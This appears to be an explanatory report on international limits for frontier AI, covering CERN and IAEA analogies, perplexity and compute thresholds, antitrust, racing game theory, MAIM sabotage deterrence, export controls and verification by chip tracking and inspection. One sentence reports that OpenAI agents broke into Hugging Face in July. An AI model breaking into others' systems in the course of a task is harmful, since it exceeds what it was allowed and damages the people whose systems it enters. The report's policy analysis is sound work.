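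Mexico needed the American market more than the United States needed Mexican airlines. Trade pressure of this kind works much less well on the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, because few governments could afford to shut out American or Chinese goods. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the ban, because inspecting a car's brakes doesn't reveal which country's model helped to design them.

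The scheme covers only civilian AI. This makes it easier for governments to accept, but a state could avoid its rules by transferring a project to its defence ministry. The scheme would still have some indirect effect on armed forces, because they now buy models from companies that depend on civilian customers. It would not cover a model that a ministry trained for itself, even if that model were the most capable in the world.

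### Where the CERN and IAEA comparisons fail

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to do research that none of them could afford alone. A CERN for AI would let countries share the cost and results of frontier research, or only of safety research. In the strict version, members would also forbid frontier work outside the joint laboratory. With no competitors, the laboratory could take the time to understand each model before training the next.

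But CERN never had to stop anyone else from doing physics. No company was making money from particle colliders, so governments gave up nothing by pooling them. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, whereas publishing a dangerous model's weights would make it available to everyone. The Large Hadron Collider also cost only about $5 billion to build, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about 130 times that for 2026 alone.

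Political conflict can disrupt even pure physics, as it did in 2024 when CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse because of the invasion of Ukraine. If a joint AI laboratory broke up over a similar conflict, each member could take home staff who knew how to build the most capable models. While the laboratory lasted, whoever controlled the only copy of a very powerful model would have no rival to restrain them. A CERN for safety research looks sensible, but a laboratory with a monopoly on frontier AI would therefore need much stronger political agreement than CERN did.

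The IAEA is a closer match because its job is to verify compliance. The agency was founded in 1957 and acquired its central role through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, most states promise not to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors account for their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with the agency's help. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of a similar body for AI.

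The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers made no such promise and accept inspections only voluntarily. An agreement on frontier AI would instead have to bind the leaders first. The IAEA also counts physical material. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium, which is hard to make and leaves traces, but anyone can copy a stolen model onto a few drives. Chips are more like plutonium than models are, because only a few companies can make the best chips. Aguirre's agency would therefore track computation.

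The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish violations itself. It refers them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. In 1993 the agency found North Korea in breach of its obligations. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after the finding. The same delay in AI would span many generations of models. Still, the world has far fewer nuclear powers than many people expected in the 1960s, so an imperfect inspectorate can be worth having.

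### What to limit

All of these designs need a measurable quantity on which to base their rules. It should increase with the danger a model poses, be hard to fake, and be known to officials before a developer builds a dangerous model.

Compute is most useful as an early signal, since a company must plan its chips and electricity long before training ends. It is a weaker guide to danger because better software keeps reducing how much compute a developer needs, a trend Epoch AI studies with an index combining many test results. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out in early 2025 that companies were also getting gains from letting models reason for longer when they answer, which rules about the scale of training do not cover.

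Capability tests, which Amodei prefers, come closest to measuring what people fear, such as whether a model can break into a bank. But the results usually come after training, and a test may miss a skill nobody thought to look for.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by another measure, perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next token). Perplexity is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words that came next.

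Suppose a model must predict two words, and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both correct words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss and which is about 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

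According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, the models' typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50%. It is difficult to choose a safe limit because a small change in the score can accompany a huge change in what a model can do, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

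A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where that limit is, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal therefore suggests what to measure but lacks most of what an agreement would need.

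Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But loss describes a model only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or writing working code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights two other problems that Anthropic raised. A limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

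OpenAI's own models show how much capability pretraining loss leaves out. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Mowshowitz similarly observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on OpenAI's graph, though they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those releases.

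Such a limit might cut the pace of progress by about half. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' models. Under a cap, those companies would also put more effort into everything it did not cover, so progress would probably be faster than half speed.

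Comparing companies is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which affect the score. A developer that wanted to look weaker could exclude the kind of text used in the official test from its training data. Its model would then predict the test text badly but might be just as good at hacking.

Perplexity is still useful. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, speaking personally, thinks it is a better basis for limits than compute because it reflects improvements in efficiency. Regulators should probably combine three measures, so that a company would have to fool all of them. They could use compute to choose which projects to watch, perplexity to detect during training that a model is unusually strong, and tests of the finished model to decide whether the company may use it.

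### Who supports what

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter focuses on AI that helps to develop AI, and it does not call for a ban or ask anyone to slow down now.

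The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later had more than 1,300. SmarterX lists Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among the signers. In its statement of support, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

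A statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". With the tools that the July letter asks for, development would instead continue until governments decided to slow it.

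The companies' own positions lie between the two. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, though Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development if needed, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has also asked for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". Altman and Brockman's November proposal resembles a prohibition in that it would require developers to prove their safeguards before each step. Its strictness would depend entirely on where the first limit was set.

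Neither these companies nor the two governments that would have to lead the effort have endorsed anything like MIRI's cap, which would make the companies' next models illegal. Existing support is for creating ways to slow or stop AI development, but there is very little agreement on when to use them.

### The antitrust problem

Even if the companies broadly agree, antitrust law is one reason they don't set limits together. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A promise not to train stronger models could count as such an agreement, and a good motive might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

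On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers argue that customers lose when companies stop competing to build better products.

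The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. Courts do not normally infer one just because rivals say or do similar things, so the case looks weak if public statements are the only evidence. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damages, and that risk may stop lawyers from letting their clients discuss limits at all. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish sharing a test for dangerous abilities, which restricts nobody's output, from agreeing not to release models before a certain date.

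Companies have two safer options in the meantime. The first is to act individually, which is how Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea that each laboratory would adopt the common limits for itself. But the more closely companies coordinate these decisions, the more the decisions resemble an agreement. The second is to ask the government for rules, as the July letter does. This is safer because American law protects competitors who lobby together, even for a rule that would reduce competition.

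A treaty would largely remove the antitrust problem. Once Congress had written the treaty's limits into law, a company that held back development would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. The treaty would also cover unwilling developers, including those in China, which no pact among American companies can bind.

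## The case for keeping a national lead, and whether rivals would keep an agreement

A treaty could formally bind Chinese developers, but opponents of international limits doubt that China would comply. They want the United States to stay ahead instead, by leaving its own developers free of such limits and restricting what rivals can buy.

President Trump takes roughly this position. On 19 November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI, which he calls "SI", was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", as does Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci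 düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Both versions reject an international cap, but if he objects only to globalist rules, he could still sign strict American ones.

### The argument for staying ahead

The main worry about an agreement is that rivals would cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only when Soviet scientists defected years later. A country that limited its AI, trusting a rival to do the same, could be similarly deceived and might never catch up.

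A lead may also protect against attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using, AsiaOne reports. A company with the better model can find and fix weaknesses in its own software before an attacker with a worse model finds them. But this works only if hospitals, banks and power companies get the better model and install the fixes in time. A lead also does not prevent accidents at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model to defend themselves.

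Supporters also expect the leading country to set standards, because customers around the world build on its models and chips and adopt its ways of testing them. China is competing for this role. Reuters' *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* reports that in 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules. When China launched the organization in July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the United States fell behind, developing countries might well adopt Chinese rules along with Chinese models. However, a technical lead is neither necessary nor sufficient for setting rules. The EU regulates American developers although it doesn't produce the most capable models, and a government that opposes regulation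 has few rules for other countries to adopt.

A pause would also delay AI's benefits. If AI-designed medicines would save a million lives a year, a one-year pause would mean a million more deaths, which is a lot to accept for a danger nobody has observed. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the pause would still be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Supporters of a lead can answer that a pause might not cut the risk at all. If a careless rival kept going, the world would lose the medicines and be no safer. They add that researchers need the most capable models to study how to align them, so slower development might also slow safety work.

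A country can try to keep its lead without developing AI as fast as it can. Amodei, for example, wants chip controls to protect the American lead so that American companies have time for safety rules.

### When a lead becomes a race

Some people go further and argue that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind this view. The first two are that AGI is feasible soon and that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other country. The other two are that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

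Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object most strongly to the second and fourth assumptions. They argue that a small lead may not be decisive. If AI improves in many steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Followers can also catch up by stealing the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can stop the most determined state hackers, they put the leading companies at level two or three. They accept that AI which rapidly improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one, but the same speed would make the AI harder to control, and no country would have the advantage if control were lost.

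They also doubt that China was racing in 2025, citing a review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support for the idea in China's public statements or investments. That evidence is now more than a year old, but their broader point doesn't depend on it. A country that races because it expects its rival to race may persuade the rival to start.

The case against pursuing a national lead is weakest if a rival would race regardless of what other countries do. Critics of pursuing a lead argue that no rival is that determined, and they take no position on what a country should do if one is. Supporters of a lead think a rival might be that determined.

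### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues instead that no country could keep a decisive lead, because its rivals would wreck the project first. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

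They reject both a treaty and an all-out race. Armed forces want the very abilities, such as hacking, that a treaty would treat as a reason to stop. Without verification, they argue, each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. But a national crash programme to build superintelligence would be just as unwise. Satellites would spot the data centre, and China would not wait quietly for the United States to dominate it or lose control of the AI. Its options, from mildest to most dangerous, would be roughly these:

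1. Spies find out what the project is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this step is probably unnecessary.
5. The attacking state threatens other targets or widens the conflict.

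Burying the data centre would do little to protect it, because hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would also take three to five times as long, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. States have little reason to bid for dominance if they all know that the attempt will fail.

They think this already describes relations between the major AI powers, but that governments must work to keep it stable. Rivals should make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what happens inside them. The rivals might also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

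This argument conflicts with Bessent's. He thinks a larger lead gives more protection, whereas on the MAIM view a large enough lead gives a frightened rival a reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues still want the United States to compete, and they recommend making advanced chips at home, adopting AI in the armed forces, and keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

Critics question whether such a standoff would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that each side needs enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. It also allows that the threat alone might be enough, because countries would police themselves to avoid provoking an attack.

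Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see more ways for deterrence by sabotage to fail. Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but not the better algorithms that let developers train a similar model on fewer chips, so it can only delay progress. If AI makes computer systems much harder to hack, missiles may be the only threat left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a secret project was there, and risk nuclear war. The rival must also understand the threat, but a leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not expect anyone to start a war over it.

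Past sabotage gives these critics some support. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, delayed the Iranian programme but didn't end it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons effort. Neither attack led to a major war, but the targets had no nuclear weapons. The MAIM paper is therefore more convincing about what a bid for dominance might provoke than about how to keep the peace afterwards.

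### A game between two states

A simple game helps show the main things that affect whether two rivals would keep an agreement to restrain themselves. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

If both states restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. Any racing, by one state or both, also creates a chance *p* of a disaster that reduces each state's payoff by 20, which is an average loss of 20*p* for each.

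| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A: 6, B: 6 | A: −20*p*, B: 10 − 20*p* |
| **A races** | A: 10 − 20*p*, B: −20*p* | A: 5 − 20*p*, B: 5 − 20*p* |

Suppose state A expects B to keep the agreement. Racing pays for A only if:

10 − 20p > 6, so p < 0.2

Now suppose A expects B to race. A gets 5 − 20*p* by racing too and −20*p* by holding back. Racing is better by 5 whatever the risk, because B's racing has already created the danger.

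| Chance of disaster | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Both race |
| 0.1 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 3 | Both race |
| 0.3 | 6 | 4 | −6 | −1 | Both restrain, or both race |

Below 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had kept the agreement. Opponents of a treaty are right that a promise alone would not hold in this case.

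When *p* is above 0.2, neither state wants to cheat on a partner that complies, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because neither state gains by stopping alone. At *p* = 0.3, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more than about 71% likely to do the same. Two governments that both fear the technology could therefore still race because neither trusts the other to stop.

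Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result with their own payoff tables. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of mutual racing because of the risks, and then lower the value of racing alone because a lead may not be decisive. After both changes, racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint, which corresponds to *p* = 0.2 here. They conclude that racing is no longer always the best choice, although it is still the better reply to a rival who races.

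The threshold of 0.2 also depends on how bad the disaster is. If it meant a loss of 400 rather than 20, racing against a restrained rival would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that in an AI race, officials might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control.

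### How much detection would be enough

Inspection can make an agreement hold even when the risk of disaster is fairly low. Suppose the other state catches a cheat with probability *d*. A cheat who is caught gains nothing, but has already run the risk of disaster. Cheating then stops paying when:

10(1 − d) − 20p < 6, so d > 0.4 − 2p

At *p* = 0.1, the other state needs to catch cheating only a little more than 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% at *p* = 0. Keeping a government honest therefore requires much stricter inspection if it thinks AI is safe than if it fears AI.

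These figures are encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but they assume a severe penalty for cheating. Under MIRI's draft, if the United States or China broke the agreement, the main consequence would be that the other resumed its own work. A cheat who was caught would then get a payoff of 5 instead of 0, before accounting for the risk of disaster. At *p* = 0.1, the chance of detection would have to exceed 40% to deter cheating. Inspectors would also have to find the cheating before it produced a decisive advantage, and whether they could depends on how they look for it.

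In this game, sabotage could deter racing as inspection could. If rivals reliably disabled more than a fifth of secret projects, racing at *p* = 0.1 would no longer be worthwhile, even without a treaty. The calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage starts a war.

### What the model leaves out

Other countries and companies could also break an agreement, and the risk that at least one does grows with the number of members. If each member independently had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be about 77% with five members and 36% with twenty. This is one reason to start with the few countries that have enough advanced chips to matter.

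Because the United States is ahead, it might get a payoff of 8 from mutual racing while China gets 2. The United States would then prefer an agreement only if the risk, *p*, were above 0.1, while China would prefer one at any level of risk. A state that is behind has more reason to ask for restraint, even if it fears AI no more than the leading state does.

Governments may also disagree about *p*. If one puts it at 0.05 and the other at 0.3, the first will race even if the second restrains itself. The second knows this and races too, since racing gives it −1 and restraint gives it −6. The more optimistic government in effect decides for both, so evidence that changed its mind could be more useful than another promise from its rival. This is a strong reason to share test results before negotiating limits.

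The game also assumes that a second hurried project adds no danger. If it did, a state might do better to hold back even after its rival had started, but with these payoffs the second project would have to raise the chance of disaster by more than 25 percentage points.

Finally, real states deal with each other repeatedly. A government that expects to deal with its rival for decades may keep an agreement to preserve the benefits of later cooperation, even when it could gain by cheating this year. Supporters of racing reply that a decisive advantage would end this repeated interaction, because the loser could no longer punish the winner. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether such an advantage exists.

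### What the two governments' behaviour reveals

The American lead in models is fairly short. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and MIRI's estimate for a unilateral American pause was similar. A 90-day wait between generations would use up about two-fifths of a seven-month lead. The gap in chips looks wider. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne, though he has an interest in presenting American policy as a success.

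Even a seven-month lead could be decisive if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if AI took over this research and sped it up tenfold, a decade of progress could fit into one year. A country that reached that point seven months before its rival could make almost six years of progress, measured at the old pace, before the rival started. The value of a lead therefore depends on whether research speeds up that much, and on whether the leader could keep control if it did.

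The United States is trying to protect its lead through export controls. It had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed's chief executive resigned in November because of scrutiny of their ties to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder.

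A rule of 16 November is meant to close this gap. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify who uses their chips. Sellers need additional licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the licences. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

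China is restricting exports too. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

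The Chinese draft is evidence for both sides of the argument. It suggests that the Chinese government regards its best AI as an asset to keep from rivals, as a state in a race would. It also suggests that the government is able and willing to restrict its own developers, which any agreement would require.

Xi's public statements are much more cooperative. In September he told Trump that their countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent "misuse and abuse", according to China's account of the talks, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes, China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence",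 although it described no specific safety mechanism.

Xi has been consistent, but he risks little by making these statements, and he doesn't propose a limit on Chinese models in any of them. A country that was behind and wanted the leading country to slow down would also have reason to make them. An offer to let foreigners inspect a large Chinese data centre would be far better evidence that China would keep an agreement, because a government that meant to cheat would be reluctant to make that offer.

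American behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest he thinks the risk of disaster is low. But in the game, two states may race even when both think the risk is high, so neither country's competitive behaviour proves that it would break an agreement with good inspection.

### Whether export controls help or hurt an agreement

Export controls could give the United States something to trade. If China wants advanced chips and cannot make them, the United States could offer them in return for limits on frontier AI that inspectors can check. Aguirre's proposed agency would similarly offer chips as a reward for joining. American policy has some flexibility, since China can already buy a second-tier Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence.

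The H200 also shows the weakness of this plan. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own chip industry. The offer of American chips will be worth less as that industry improves, and the controls give China a reason to improve it. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind, the United States has time to negotiate, but its bargaining position will probably weaken.

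A restriction is only useful as a bargaining chip if the government is also willing to relax it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the US government justifies the November rule on national security grounds and doesn't offer to relax it in return for anything. Tang reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China. That would make it harder for a president to promise chips in a negotiation, although a promise that Congress supported would be more credible.

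There is some evidence that controls damage trust. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the two countries' fragile détente, and their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thinks the governments may prefer to build trust on easier subjects, such as farm trade, before turning to AI and chips.

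But the damage so far looks limited. The United States issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia. Three days later Xi received him warmly and asked for more coordination on AI. One would expect a much worse reception if controls made cooperation impossible, although a friendly meeting isn't the same as letting inspectors into a data centre.

The policies that accompany the controls probably matter more than the controls themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing when its priorities are to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow its rivals. The November rule and Trump's speech in Shenzhen, three days apart, fit both parts of that definition. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to win rather than to make AI safer. The rule would look quite different alongside binding limits on American developers and an offer to relax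 it if China accepted similar limits.

The Treasury could make that offer. It leads the AI talks with China and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote the November rule with the National Security Council. The rule may also help an agreement in a way its drafters did not intend, because it requires records of who is using advanced chips and where, and inspectors would need those records.

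## Whether compliance could be checked, including in military data centres

The November export rule requires records for only some chips abroad. An agreement on frontier AI would also need records for data centres in the United States and China, including those that their armed forces run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give inspectors two tasks: checking that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and checking that the state does no undeclared computing. The second task is harder because undeclared work can take place in a hidden data centre or on spare chips in a known one.

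An imperfect verification system could still be useful, since even a moderate chance of getting caught may deter a government from cheating. But the system has to work even when that government controls the building, the software and most of the people involved.

### How many chips a banned run needs

Most estimates use Nvidia's H100 chip as their unit. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A developer that wants to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) therefore needs:

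10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

A training run a tenth of the size needs a tenth as many chips. The power figures below follow Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which estimates that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Rule or proposal at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | Ceiling in Aguirre's proposal |
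| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | California's SB 53 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Presumption of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.29 MW | Ceiling in MIRI's draft |

MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 of these chips without monitoring. Sixteen chips would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Large runs are easier to catch than small ones, even if inspectors only make spot checks. Suppose a country has a million chips, and every chip that took part in a banned run still holds evidence of it. If 29,000 chips took part, inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one by examining about 80 at random. If only 290 took part, inspectors would have to examine about 7,900 for the same chance.

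*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates that about 232 inspectors worldwide, each examining 1,000 chips a year, could catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end with 90% probability. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same method, enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than 2,000 inspectors. These estimates hold only if every chip keeps a log of its work and the inspectors know where all the chips are, neither of which is true today.

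### Layers of checks

No single method covers both declared and undeclared computing, so most proposals combine several.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | New chips that never reach a registered owner | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before tracking began | Possible now for most new chips |
| Satellite and power data | Data centres above about 10 MW | Small or disguised sites, and what any site computes | Available now |
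| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips, broken seals | What the chips compute, and sites nobody suspects | Depends mainly on consent |
| Devices on or near the chips | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Hidden sites and well-disguised work | Laboratory tests and designs |
| Rerunning declared training | False descriptions of a run | Runs that nobody declared | Early pilots |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Any violation that enough people know about | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Available now, but unreliable |

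### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to track at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each new chip's serial number and follow it to a registered data centre. As China builds up its own chip industry, inspectors would need the same access to Chinese factories.

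Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but think around a million might stay unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete about 35 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so ownership records alone cannot rule out a secret project. The records would still make such a project riskier because even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, as Scher and colleagues point out.

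Records also go out of date when someone moves or smuggles a chip. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to the annual defence bill, would require a way to check whether anyone has diverted an exported chip. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

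The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. Foster got nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

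In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises another option in the bill, "periodic" audits of the sites that hold the chips. Inspectors need to arrive at random or on very short notice; otherwise the owner can move the evidence first. The bill also covers only chips outside the United States, whereas China would want to know about chips inside the country.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below.

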